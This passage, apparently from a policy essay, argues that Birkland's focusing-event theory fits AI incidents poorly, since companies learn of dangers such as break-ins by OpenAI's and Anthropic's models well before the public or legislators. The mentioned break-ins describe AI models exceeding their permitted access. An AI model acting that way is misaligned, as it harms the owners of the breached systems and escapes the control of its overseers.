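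Birkland's theory may also apply less well to the next AI scare because he studied sudden events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Nobody could hide an oil spill in Alaska for long. The first signs of the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came weeks or months before the public heard anything. A company that learns of a danger first can fix it, play it down or prepare its case before any legislator knows about it.
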